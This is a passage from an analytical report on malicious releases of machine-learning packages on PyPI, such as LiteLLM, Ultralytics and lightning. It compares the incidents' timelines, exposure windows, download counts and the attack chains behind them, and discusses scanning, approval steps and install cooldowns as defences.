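Scanning releases before publication could also delay the outside researchers PyPI depends on, because they can only examine public files. If PyPI hid new releases for five minutes, these researchers would lose that time unless PyPI gave them special access. Some companies would object to such access because they want to test or withhold a release privately before anyone else sees it. Even a perfect scan covers only what exists at the time. One participant described a release that accepts any version of another package below 2. If an attacker publishes a malicious version 1.10 of that package the next day, new installs of the first release become dangerous even though its own files haven't changed.

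Under a related proposal, which would not need a scanner, the automated build could upload a release but not publish it. A maintainer would have to approve the release on PyPI with separate credentials. An attacker who had stolen only an upload token, as in the attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx in March 2026, could not have published the release. But many maintainers would not use an optional second step. One participant in the thread expected to skip it because he would seldom check anything between the two approvals.

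### How far PyPI's own plan has come

The Python Software Foundation (PSF) plans to use the $1.5 million from Anthropic to help develop tools for "automated proactive review of all packages uploaded to PyPI", to improve on the current process, which reacts only to reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Invests $1.5 Million in the Python Software Foundation* reproduces the PSF's announcement of January 2026.

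"Proactive" could mean that the tools hold a release until they have checked it, as npm does, or that they scan it just after publication and alert PyPI. Scanning after publication would be easier to introduce and would delay nobody. For telnyx, it could have removed most of the 105 minutes before the first report. But PyPI would have to decide whether its own scanner's alerts count as trusted reports.

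Nearly a year later, there is little public sign of the new tools. Larson's slides from spring 2026 list staged releases among the next steps, and Hopper does not expect staging before 2027. The stricter upload checks that PyPI announced on its blog in late 2026 concern file formats, not malicious code. The PSF may have made progress without announcing it, but PyPI still depends on outsiders to report malicious releases.

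## Response times in the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI on 24 March 2026 and again on 21 October. PyPI quarantined the project after about two and a half hours in March and after an hour and 40 minutes in October. PyPI and LiteLLM have published enough timestamps to show where most of the delay arose, though an important one is missing for October.

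### Why LiteLLM's users hold so many keys

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 models in a single format, OpenAI's, as Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* explains. Developers can import it as a library or run it as a proxy server for many programs. The proxy's database may hold keys for every model provider the organisation uses.

TecnoAndroid reports that LiteLLM has 92 million downloads a month and that its users include NVIDIA, Netflix, AT&T and Okta. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Sonatype's researchers, who point out that an attacker who compromises LiteLLM can collect secrets without breaking into the systems behind it.

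### The March attack

The March attackers reached LiteLLM through the security scanner Trivy. Its maker, Aqua, had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Help Net Security, Aqua thinks the attackers may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. On 19 March they redirected version tags for Trivy's GitHub automation to a malicious release, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes. Five days later they used LiteLLM's stolen PyPI token.

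Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) gives clock times for most of what followed. PyPI has published only the intervals, so the two times marked "about" come from adding those intervals to the time of the first upload.

| Time (UTC) | Event on 24 March |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8, which adds a start-up file |
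| 11:48 | Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovers the malware |
| about 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report |
| 12:44 | Attackers flood the public GitHub discussion with spam |
| about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| 15:27 | The malicious versions are gone from PyPI |

PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI gives the total as 2 hours 32 minutes, a minute more than the sum, presumably because of rounding.

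McMahon noticed the attack because a bug made his computer run out of memory. The start-up file in 1.82.8 launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that without this bug the attackers would still be stealing secrets unnoticed, which is probably too pessimistic. Sonatype says its tools had already flagged both versions, and three days later somebody reported the same group's malicious telnyx releases within 1 hour 45 minutes, although by then people were looking for the group's work.

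The OpenSSF's Package Analysis system may also have detected 1.82.8 early. Its entry in the OSV malware record is timestamped 11:15, about 43 minutes before PyPI's first report, but it is unclear whether the system flagged the release then or only processed it. The entry did not reach the OSV record until 26 March, so it could not have warned anyone on the day.

The 13 user reports that PyPI received were probably not all independent. According to Snyk, McMahon's disclosure spread to Reddit and Hacker News within an hour, and many of the reporters may have read it there.

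The attackers also tried to disrupt the response. At 12:44 they used a network of automated accounts to spam the GitHub discussion of the attack, and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". PyPI has its own reporting channels, so this should not have delayed the quarantine directly, but it could have kept LiteLLM's users from learning what had happened. PyPI's public advisory appeared at 16:15, according to Openwall (2026), so tools that check Python's advisory database would have found no entry for the attack until about three hours after the quarantine.

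### Checking PyPI's estimate of unpinned installs

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned compares the download rate of the malicious versions with LiteLLM's normal traffic. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine:

119,000 downloads / 152 minutes = 783 a minute

PyPI puts normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, or 1,488 to 1,984 a minute. At those rates, 783 installs a minute is 39% to 53% of normal traffic, which is close to PyPI's range.

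Trend Micro gives a higher figure for normal traffic, 3,408,615 downloads in one day, or 2,367 a minute. At that rate, the unpinned share was only 33%. PyPI could determine the actual share by counting all LiteLLM downloads during the same 152 minutes.

It is safe to say that between a third and a half of LiteLLM downloads took the newest release. This range counts downloads rather than people, and scanners and mirrors that fetch every new release make the unpinned share look larger.

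### Why estimates of the March window range from 40 minutes to 5.5 hours

Published accounts disagree about how long the March versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* (Shi's AI Notebook, 2026) reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (Xygeni, 2026) reports 5.5 hours.

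| Account | Window | End of the window |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Quarantine |
| Shi's AI Notebook | 46 minutes | Quarantine |
| Sonatype | At least 2 hours | Not stated |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Quarantine |
| Snyk and Integrity360 | About 3 hours | Quarantine, at 13:38 |
| Xygeni | 5.5 hours | Deletion, at about 16:00 |

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) write in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, 5 hours 21 minutes after the first upload. This is the longest estimate because it measures the time to deletion, whereas the exposure window ends at quarantine.

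The two shortest estimates cannot be right if they start at the first upload. Forty minutes would put the quarantine at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon found the malware. PyPI was still serving 1.82.8 after he found it, because his assistant then downloaded a fresh copy, according to Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. It is unclear how LiteLLM arrived at 40 minutes. The count of 46,996 downloads could still be accurate for the first 46 minutes. Downloads would then have averaged about 1,020 a minute in that period and 680 a minute afterwards, which is plausible if mirrors and scanners quickly fetched the new versions.

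PyPI's quarantine time is therefore 27 minutes earlier than the 13:38 that Snyk and Integrity360 give. Counting 2 hours 32 minutes from the second upload, at 10:52, gives 13:24, which is still 14 minutes earlier. Perhaps 13:38 is when someone outside PyPI first noticed the quarantine.

PyPI's figure is the best measure of the response because PyPI imposed the quarantine, has the records of when it did so, and measured to the point when installs stopped. A team looking for infected machines should use the longest window instead, because mirrors and caches may have served the files after the quarantine, and checking a few extra hours of logs takes little work. LiteLLM therefore tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

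However, the same page offers two user-contributed scripts that search build logs for the malicious versions, and their default window ends at 12:44. If PyPI quarantined the project at 13:11, the scripts would miss the last 27 minutes, when users downloaded the malware about 21,000 times. Both scripts come with a note to adjust the dates, but somebody in a hurry could easily change the date and not the hours.

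### The October attack

In October the malicious release, 1.107.0, came from LiteLLM's own release system. It also reached the official container images, which the March compromise had not affected. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the project's final account. The quarantine time comes from the security company Wiz, as reported by The Vanguard USA.

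| Time (UTC) | Event on 21 October |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The malicious release appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected container images become available |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of the attack |
| 13:20 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| 13:51 | GitHub's container registry stops serving the images |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the last images from Docker Hub |

Jensen and Wang write that the PyPI release was "frozen by" 13:23, which fits a quarantine at 13:20. The release was therefore available on PyPI for about 100 minutes. It stayed on Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, for 2 hours 33 minutes because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that account. The release had appeared at 4:40 in the morning in California, an hour later in the day than the March uploads.

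According to Help Net Security, the infected images carried the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` as well as the version number, so users who pulled the stable image also received the malware. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry did not receive it.

Early accounts of the October compromise contain mistakes, as those of the March one did. LiteLLM's first post put the attack at 4:00 a.m. PST (12:00 UTC), 20 minutes after the release had appeared. It also said the attackers had probably got in through a recently patched flaw and taken the GitHub tokens from an internal server's logs. Two days later, Jensen and Wang traced the attack to a leaked key instead and warned that some earlier updates had been wrong.

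### What filled the time between detection and quarantine

TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies identified the October release within six minutes, but names neither the companies nor a source. The closest first-hand claim comes from Aisle, a security start-up, which said it caught the package 3 minutes and 14 seconds after publication, according to Lupa.cz's Czech report *Zatímco se řešily chyby v PHP, útočníci propašovali malware*. The six-minute figure is plausible but poorly supported, because Aisle is only one company and is describing its own product. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, after the quarantine, but its publication time doesn't show when Socket's scanner flagged the release.

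If the six-minute figure is right, 94 of the 100 minutes came after detection. According to The Vanguard USA, Wiz used data from ClickPy, a public site for PyPI download statistics, to put the number of downloads at about 49,000, or 490 a minute. Assuming a steady rate, they divide like this:

| Period | Length | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to first detection | 6 minutes | 3,000 |
| First detection until LiteLLM knew | About 73 minutes | 36,000 |
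| LiteLLM knew until quarantine | About 21 minutes | 10,000 |

LiteLLM's team seems to have acted quickly once it knew. The public accounts do not explain the middle period, when most of the damage that a faster response could have prevented occurred. Jensen and Wang do not say when anyone first told PyPI. Lupa.cz reports that Aisle's founders drew attention to the attack and that PyPI quarantined the release afterwards, but it does not say whom the founders told or when.

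There are three likely explanations, and each would need a different remedy. The companies may have warned only their customers at first, in which case they need to report to PyPI sooner. They may have reported the release to PyPI at once, but the reports waited for an administrator because it was not yet 8 a.m. on the US east coast. Or the reports may not have met PyPI's threshold for automatic quarantine. PyPI could show which explanation is correct by publishing the time of each report, as it published the intervals for March.

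Emergency fixes for serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, came out on the same day. Aisle's Ondřej Vlček reasonably argues that, in general, attackers do best when defenders are busy with another crisis. But there is no evidence that the PHP emergency delayed PyPI or LiteLLM, or that the attackers, who had been inside LiteLLM's systems for 11 days, planned around it.

### Comparing the two responses

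| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest detection that a company claims | Within seconds (Sonatype) | 3 minutes 14 seconds (Aisle) |
| First report to PyPI | 79 minutes after upload | Not known |
| Upload to quarantine | 152 minutes | About 100 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Downloads per minute | 783 | 490 |
| Share of the normal rate | 45% | 21% |
| Official container images | Clean | Infected for up to 153 minutes |

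In the row for the normal rate, the March figure is the middle of PyPI's weekly range. The October figure is 23 million downloads a week, which Help Net Security attributes to Socket.

The second attack led to 59% fewer downloads than the one in March. At March's download rate, the second attack's 100-minute window would have produced about 78,000 downloads. Faster quarantine therefore accounts for 41,000 of the difference, and the lower download rate accounts for the other 29,000.

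The lower rate is surprising because LiteLLM's normal traffic had grown. More users may have been pinning versions by then, since LiteLLM had told people in March to pin a safe version. Some may have set a cooldown on new releases, which PyPI recommended after the March attack. The gap may also be partly due to different counting methods, since PyPI counted the March downloads itself, while October's figure comes from ClickPy, and the two may treat downloads by mirrors and scanners differently.

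Either total could be higher or lower than the number of infected machines. The totals include downloads by scanners and mirrors, and some people who downloaded 1.82.7 in March never imported the file that ran its malware. But a single download can end up in a container image that a company runs on hundreds of machines, and neither total includes people who pulled October's infected images. The Vanguard USA repeats a report that the October attack probably hit tens of thousands of users. That estimate could be far off if it treats each download as a user.

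There is good evidence that PyPI responded faster in October, but only weak evidence that fewer people were harmed. October was clearly worse for users of the official container image.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent October

In March the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to upload files directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release system. LiteLLM replaced that system within a week. According to IT-Administrator, releases then went through a private repository and trusted publishing, LiteLLM signed its container images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. With these safeguards, a stolen PyPI token alone would no longer have been enough to publish a release.

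These measures moved the point of trust from PyPI to GitHub, and in October the attackers had control of GitHub. Jensen and Wang describe how they got it:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
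2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attackers used the key to enter the platform. There they found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository.
3. With the owner's token, they ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
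4. They proposed a change that would make the release system take its code from their own lookalike repository. They couldn't get the approvals they needed, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection and pushed the change directly.
5. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step was supposed to require the office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. It wanted to publish bug fixes more often. The change made the attack easier, but the attack would probably have succeeded without it, because Jensen and Wang concede that someone with an owner's token could have removed the rule.

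Two-factor authentication did not help because the stolen token came from GitHub's command-line tool. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it does not require this for these tokens.

Both attacks followed an incomplete clean-up by a team that knew about the exposure. Aqua left some old credentials working while it replaced the others, and LiteLLM failed to disable one key. A list of exposed credentials is therefore of little use unless somebody checks afterwards that each one no longer works.

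The proposed separate approval step on PyPI might have stopped October's attack, because control of GitHub alone would not have been enough to publish a release. An automatic alert when somebody disables a repository's protection could also have warned LiteLLM, although the attackers might have published before anyone read it.

After the attack, LiteLLM removed every member but one from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers. In November it stopped using a stored key to sign its container images, according to LiteLLM (2026). Attackers can no longer steal that key, but the change would not have prevented the October release, which LiteLLM's system signed in the normal way.

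Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, notes that nobody has established a link between the October attackers and TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### What the attackers did with the stolen data

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations, according to Help Net Security. That is roughly one for every 48 downloads. A domain in the archive doesn't prove that the attackers got into that company's systems, since a stolen file can contain a customer's or supplier's address. The archive may also be incomplete.

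In October the attackers began testing Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after stealing them. According to Wiz, the credentials came from build machines and Kubernetes clusters, and the attackers were looking for access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Security researchers call running models at a victim's expense "LLMjacking". In a few cases the attackers also listed the victim's users, roles and access keys.

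A victim who installed the release as soon as it appeared had until about 16:10 UTC before the attackers began testing credentials, if Wiz saw the first attempts. Socket published its analysis at 13:41, which left about two and a half hours to read it, find the affected machines and revoke their keys. A company that waited until the next day was probably too late to prevent the first use of its credentials.

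The attackers seem to have used the October backdoor less. The backdoor read its download server's address from a file on GitHub. When Socket looked on 21 October, the file was empty, and Ankura reports that researchers saw only test values in it before GitHub took it down.

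## Response times in other compromised machine-learning packages

Response times for machine-learning packages other than LiteLLM come mostly from security companies, news reports and public GitHub discussions. The data are less complete than for LiteLLM, but they allow a rough comparison of how soon somebody noticed each attack, how long the malware stayed on PyPI and how many people could have downloaded it.

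### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch, a major framework for building and training models, publishes nightly builds for testing its newest code. In 2022 the Linux builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch offered on its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. Pip gives neither index priority, so the attacker had probably used a higher version number, though PyTorch says this happened because PyPI takes precedence over other indexes.

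PyTorch's team learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December and warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build with pip since 25 December. If it was uploaded on the 25th, it had been available for about five days. PyTorch doesn't say who reported the package, when PyPI deleted it or how many people downloaded it.

The malware read SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them out. It ran only if a program imported the triton library, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of stable PyTorch releases were not affected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

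Although torchtriton was a new project on PyPI, existing install commands already fetched a package by that name. It therefore spread in the same way as a compromised release, without users having to mistype anything.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Attackers published four malicious versions of ultralytics in two waves. The times come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

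| Version | Uploaded (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min |

For nearly 22 hours in total, at least one malicious version was available. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), at the security company HiddenLayer, wrote that the packages were available for over 12 hours, which is right for the first version but leaves out more than nine hours when others were available.

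Users noticed the attack because mining cryptocurrency takes a lot of computing power. The first public sign came 2 hours 55 minutes after the upload, when someone complained that Google had blocked their account on Colab, its Python notebook service, for mining. Nobody told Ultralytics that its PyPI release differed from its source code until 05:34, when 70% of the first window had passed. The release was removed 3 hours 41 minutes later.

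The build system that produced version 8.3.41 was still compromised after that version was removed. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attackers had targeted a cache, a store of files that the build system reuses. Three and a half hours after the removal, a maintainer started the build of 8.3.42, probably as a clean replacement, and the system produced another malicious release.

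In the second wave, the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI. Ultralytics had adopted trusted publishing, but an older PyPI token still worked, and the attackers used it. The project had banned one of their GitHub accounts on 5 December, but the ban did not revoke the token. PyPI could tell the two waves apart because the later releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. A scanner could have made the same check as soon as the files appeared.

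In the second wave, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly identified both versions as malicious at 04:00 on Saturday, 2 hours 18 minutes after the first upload. Both remained on PyPI for another six hours.

PyPI's administrators had been able to quarantine projects since August. A quarantine blocks uploads, so the project can't have been quarantined when the later versions appeared. A quarantine lasting until Ultralytics had revoked every token would have prevented the second wave, but it would also have blocked clean installs for days. Neither PyPI nor Snyk gives a download count for any of the four versions.

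### elementary-data, April 2026

The package elementary-data monitors the quality of data that companies prepare with a system called dbt. It is mainly a data tool, though Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* describes it as monitoring machine-learning systems.

Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, reports that an attacker uploaded the malicious version 0.23.3 at 22:20 UTC on Friday 24 April. Less than 11 minutes earlier, the attacker had posted a GitHub comment that the project's automation ran as code. The release's only change from the previous version was an added start-up file, `elementary.pth`, which stole credentials. An infected container image appeared a few minutes after the upload.

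A user named crisperik found the encoded code, noticed that it resembled the attack on LiteLLM and reported it on GitHub at 06:18 on Saturday, almost eight hours after the upload. Another user confirmed the finding within minutes and alerted the maintainers on Slack. The maintainers removed the release at 09:45, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3083* (2026), so it was available for 11 hours 24 minutes. Masiero gives the same removal time in *Script Injection and Data Theft*, while Techzine rounds the period to about twelve hours.

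An automated system may have detected the malware much sooner. The OSV record includes an entry from the OpenSSF's Package Analysis system timestamped 22:54, about 34 minutes after the upload, but the entry did not reach the malware database until 27 April. If the timestamp marks when the system detected the malware, 95% of the window came after detection.

Sharma describes reports to the project but none to PyPI. Anyone who finds a compromised release on a weekend should contact both, because a PyPI administrator can quarantine the project while its maintainers are asleep.

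Masiero reports more than a million downloads in the previous month, or about 23 a minute. At that rate, there would have been at most about 16,000 downloads while the malicious version was available, but the actual number of downloads of 0.23.3 is unknown.

### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a framework that handles much of the routine code for training PyTorch models. On Thursday 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions of its main package, lightning. These versions started stealing credentials when a program imported them. The upload, detection and quarantine times below come from *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave* (Plate, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs. The GitHub events come from Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026).

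| Time (UTC) | Event on 30 April |
|---|---|
| 12:45 | Attackers upload version 2.6.2 |
| 12:50 | Endor Labs flags it |
| 12:52 | Attackers upload version 2.6.3 |
| 13:14 | A user posts the first warning on GitHub |
| 13:27 | An account belonging to the project closes the warning |
| 14:12 | A maintainer confirms that the team is investigating |
| About 15:00 | PyPI quarantines the project |

The malware was available for about 2 hours 15 minutes. Endor Labs says its scanner detected it in five minutes, while Snyk puts automated detection at roughly 18 minutes. By either figure, most of that time came after a scanner had detected the malware. It is not known when PyPI received its first report.

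The account that closed the warning, pl-ghost, normally runs automated jobs, and attackers had probably taken it over. Peter van der Zee, an engineer at the security company Socket, posted three more warnings. The account closed all three, the last two in under 90 seconds. This could have kept users from learning of the attack, but there is no evidence that it delayed PyPI.

The attackers also benefited from an unfinished release. According to Snyk, the project had tagged version 2.6.2 in March but failed to publish it, and ten days before the attack someone had asked why it was missing from PyPI. A scanner that looked only for a matching tag would have cleared the malicious 2.6.2. Costa says in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that neither version had a tag, but Snyk gives the tag's date and creator, so its account is probably correct.

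Anyone searching for infected machines needs the exact package name. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* calls the hijacked package pytorch-lightning, but Snyk found that pytorch-lightning is a separate package, still available to install, and was clean.

Snyk cites 311,027 downloads of lightning a day, or 216 a minute, which gives an upper bound of about 29,000 downloads during the window. Costa's figure of more than 11 million a month would raise the bound to about 34,000. If PyPI had quarantined the project when Endor Labs flagged it, the bound would have been about 1,100.

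### mistralai, May 2026

Mistral (2026) says that attackers uploaded mistralai 2.4.6 to PyPI between midnight and 1 a.m. UTC on 12 May, and that the malicious release was taken down between 3 and 4 a.m. The incident page *mistralai* gives the upload time as 00:05. The release was therefore available for about three to four hours.

The malware came from a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and Mistral traced the compromise to one developer's infected device. The same attack had already reached npm, where malicious versions of Mistral's JavaScript packages were available from 22:45 to 01:53, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735 · Npm · @Mistralai/Mistralai+2* (2026). The Python release appeared 80 minutes after they did. Anyone who had identified the npm versions by then could have warned PyPI to watch Mistral's project.

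PyPI quarantined the malicious Python release within hours of Microsoft's disclosure. It is unclear when PyPI first heard of the release or how many people downloaded it. Defenders were also dealing with the worm elsewhere. SafeDep counted over 400 malicious npm versions and at least two affected PyPI packages in the same wave.

### agent-framework, November 2026

Microsoft's Agent Framework is software for building AI agents. On Tuesday 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of its PyPI package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Both contained malware that ran whenever Python started and tried to steal credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build system. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also puts the uploads roughly half an hour apart.

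Aikido advises anyone who installed either version between 20:35 and roughly 21:20 UTC to replace their credentials. The second version was available for only about 12 of those 45 minutes. It is unclear who first reported the attack to PyPI.

The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, or 4.4 a minute, which comes to about 200 over 45 minutes. That is very few compared with the other attacks, though Aikido warns that "even a 45-minute window adds up".

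### All the incidents together

The next table adds LiteLLM and telnyx. For those two, the third column shows when PyPI received its first report. For torchtriton, it shows when the project learned of the attack, and for the rest, it shows the first public sign. "Up to" marks an upper bound calculated from normal traffic.

| Package and date | Available on PyPI | Upload to first known report | Downloads | Source of the window |
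|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | About 5 days | Unknown | PyTorch |
| ultralytics 8.3.41, 4 December 2024 | 12 h 24 min | 2 h 55 min | Unknown | Snyk |
| ultralytics 8.3.42, 5 December 2024 | 1 h | Unknown | Unknown | Snyk |
| ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, 7 December 2024 | 8 h 27 min | 2 h 18 min | Unknown | Snyk |
| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 19 min | Over 119,000 | PyPI |
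| telnyx, 27 March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 45 min | Unknown | PyPI |
| elementary-data, 24 April 2026 | 11 h 24 min | 7 h 57 min | Up to 16,000 | OSV |
| lightning, 30 April 2026 | About 2 h 15 min | 29 min | Up to 29,000 | Plate |
| mistralai, 12 May 2026 | 3 to 4 h | Unknown | Unknown | Mistral |
| LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | About 1 h 40 min | Unknown | About 49,000 | LiteLLM and Wiz |
| agent-framework, 17 November 2026 | About 45 min | Unknown | Up to 200 | Aikido |

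Response times seem to depend heavily on when the malicious release was uploaded. All five windows of under three hours began on a weekday between about 6:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the US east coast. The three windows of more than eight hours, apart from torchtriton's, all ran through the American night. With so few cases this could be chance, but it fits PyPI's lack of round-the-clock staff, and most maintainers are also asleep at night.

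### Why popularity can matter more than speed

The upper bounds come from a simple product:

Upper bound = normal downloads per minute × minutes available

This assumes that every download during the window took the malicious version, but many users pin an older one. In the two attacks on LiteLLM, the malicious versions were downloaded at about 45% and 21% of the normal rate. Applying these shares to the other packages gives a more realistic range.

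| Package | Normal downloads per minute | Minutes available | Upper bound | At LiteLLM's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lightning | 216 | 135 | 29,000 | 6,000–13,000 |
| elementary-data | 23 | 684 | 16,000 | 3,000–7,000 |
| agent-framework | 4.4 | 45 | 200 | 40–90 |

Lightning's malicious release was available for a fifth as long as elementary-data's, but its upper bound is nearly twice as high. Agent-framework and LiteLLM differ even more. LiteLLM's malicious release passed 200 downloads in about 25 seconds in October. At its normal download rate, agent-framework would have taken more than a week to reach LiteLLM's total of 49,000.

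Removing the malicious release of lightning a minute sooner prevents up to 216 downloads, while doing the same for agent-framework prevents four or five. Administrators with several reports waiting should therefore open the one about the most popular project first. Security companies could help by including the package's normal download rate in their reports.

These estimates are rough. Monthly averages don't reflect the difference in downloads between a Tuesday afternoon and a Friday night, so the true bound for elementary-data was probably lower. For a small package, the bound may be too low to cover all downloads, because mirrors and scanners fetch every new release regardless of how many people use it. It is still a reasonable limit on installs by real users.

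Some downloads do more harm than others. A token stolen from a company's build system may let an attacker publish more malware, as happened with Trivy and LiteLLM. Two hundred installs of agent-framework on build systems could therefore do more harm than thousands on machines that hold no secrets.

### Lookalikes last longer but reach fewer people

Attackers also create new packages to trick machine-learning developers. In January 2025, for example, somebody uploaded packages named deepseeek and deepseekai to imitate software from the AI company DeepSeek.

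People install lookalike packages only by mistake, so a lookalike can stay available for years and still reach fewer people than a compromised release. The credential stealer that Toda and Mori describe was downloaded 37,100 times in more than three and a half years, or about 28 times a day. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 reached 37,100 downloads in roughly 47 minutes.

Much of the difference between the hours in the table and the average of 209 days in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* comes from comparing two kinds of attack. A popular library has thousands of users who may notice a fault within minutes, whereas a package that hardly anyone installs can go unnoticed for years. The difference therefore doesn't mean that defenders have become hundreds of times faster.

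### Missing cases and missing times

The table includes only compromised releases that somebody caught, so it omits any that are still available because nobody has noticed them. Several of the known attacks also had side effects that exposed them. The Ultralytics malware used so much computing power that Google blocked accounts, and a bug in the LiteLLM malware crashed a computer. Malware without such effects might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it is.

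Some known attacks are missing because their times are incomplete. Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, describes three malicious versions of xinference, a tool for running AI models, that were published on 22 April 2026. A user noticed the malware searching for passwords. OX Security dates the malicious source code change to 04:08 UTC, but Satou gives only the date on which maintainers yanked the versions. NSFOCUS's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Poisoning Warning* (2026) says the maintainers removed the versions, which, unlike yanking, would have protected users who had pinned one of them.

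Security companies supplied many of the times in the table, and they have an interest in showing that their scanners were fast. They also tend to write about famous projects. Errors in the reported times matter most for short windows, because a ten-minute error would change agent-framework's window by more than 20% but elementary-data's by less than 2%.

Different parties can also end an exposure window. PyPI quarantined lightning, while maintainers deleted elementary-data's release. An average of the two windows would mix PyPI's response time with the maintainers' and would not measure the performance of either.

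### Is the response getting faster?

The windows in the table fell from five days in 2022 to 45 minutes in November 2026, but not steadily. In April 2026, elementary-data's window was almost as long as that of the first Ultralytics version 16 months earlier, and one of the Ultralytics versions lasted only an hour. The table also has no incidents from 2025.

The seven incidents of 2026 form 21 pairs, and the later incident had the shorter window in 16 of them, using an estimate of three and a half hours for mistralai. If dates and window lengths were unrelated, a count of at least 16 would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests that windows may have shortened over the year, but the result depends on the two attacks from October onward. Among the five earlier incidents, the later window was shorter in 5 of 10 pairs, which shows no trend. Both of the late attacks also began on a weekday when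 people on the US east coast were awake or about to start work.

Recent windows also look shorter because the table omits attacks that have not yet been discovered. In early December 2026, an attack that began on 17 November could have a recorded window of at most 18 days, while an attack from 2022 could have gone unnoticed for almost four years and still appear in the table.

Suppose that throughout a year, nine in ten compromised releases last three hours and the tenth goes unnoticed for 200 days, for an average of about 20 days. A list compiled in early December would omit the 200-day cases that began after 19 May, because nobody would have noticed them yet. Its average for the second half of the year would therefore be three hours, wrongly suggesting that response times had greatly improved.

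In 2026, defenders repeatedly stopped attacks on popular packages within four hours, and in October and November they did so within two hours. The evidence doesn't show whether the typical response has become faster since 2022.

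## Setting a waiting period before new releases are installed

Somebody has to find a malicious release before PyPI can remove it, so the exposure window can't shrink to zero. Users can protect themselves by setting a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age. This gives other people time to examine a release first. With a one-day cooldown, a user installing modelroute at 10:00 would have received 1.9.0 instead of the malicious 1.9.1, which had been uploaded an hour earlier. PyPI would have deleted 1.9.1 by the next morning.

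A cooldown of d days blocks an attack completely if the exposure window W is shorter than d. If W is longer, the user is exposed for the remaining W − d days. The malicious torchtriton package was available for about five days, so a three-day cooldown would have left about two days of exposure.

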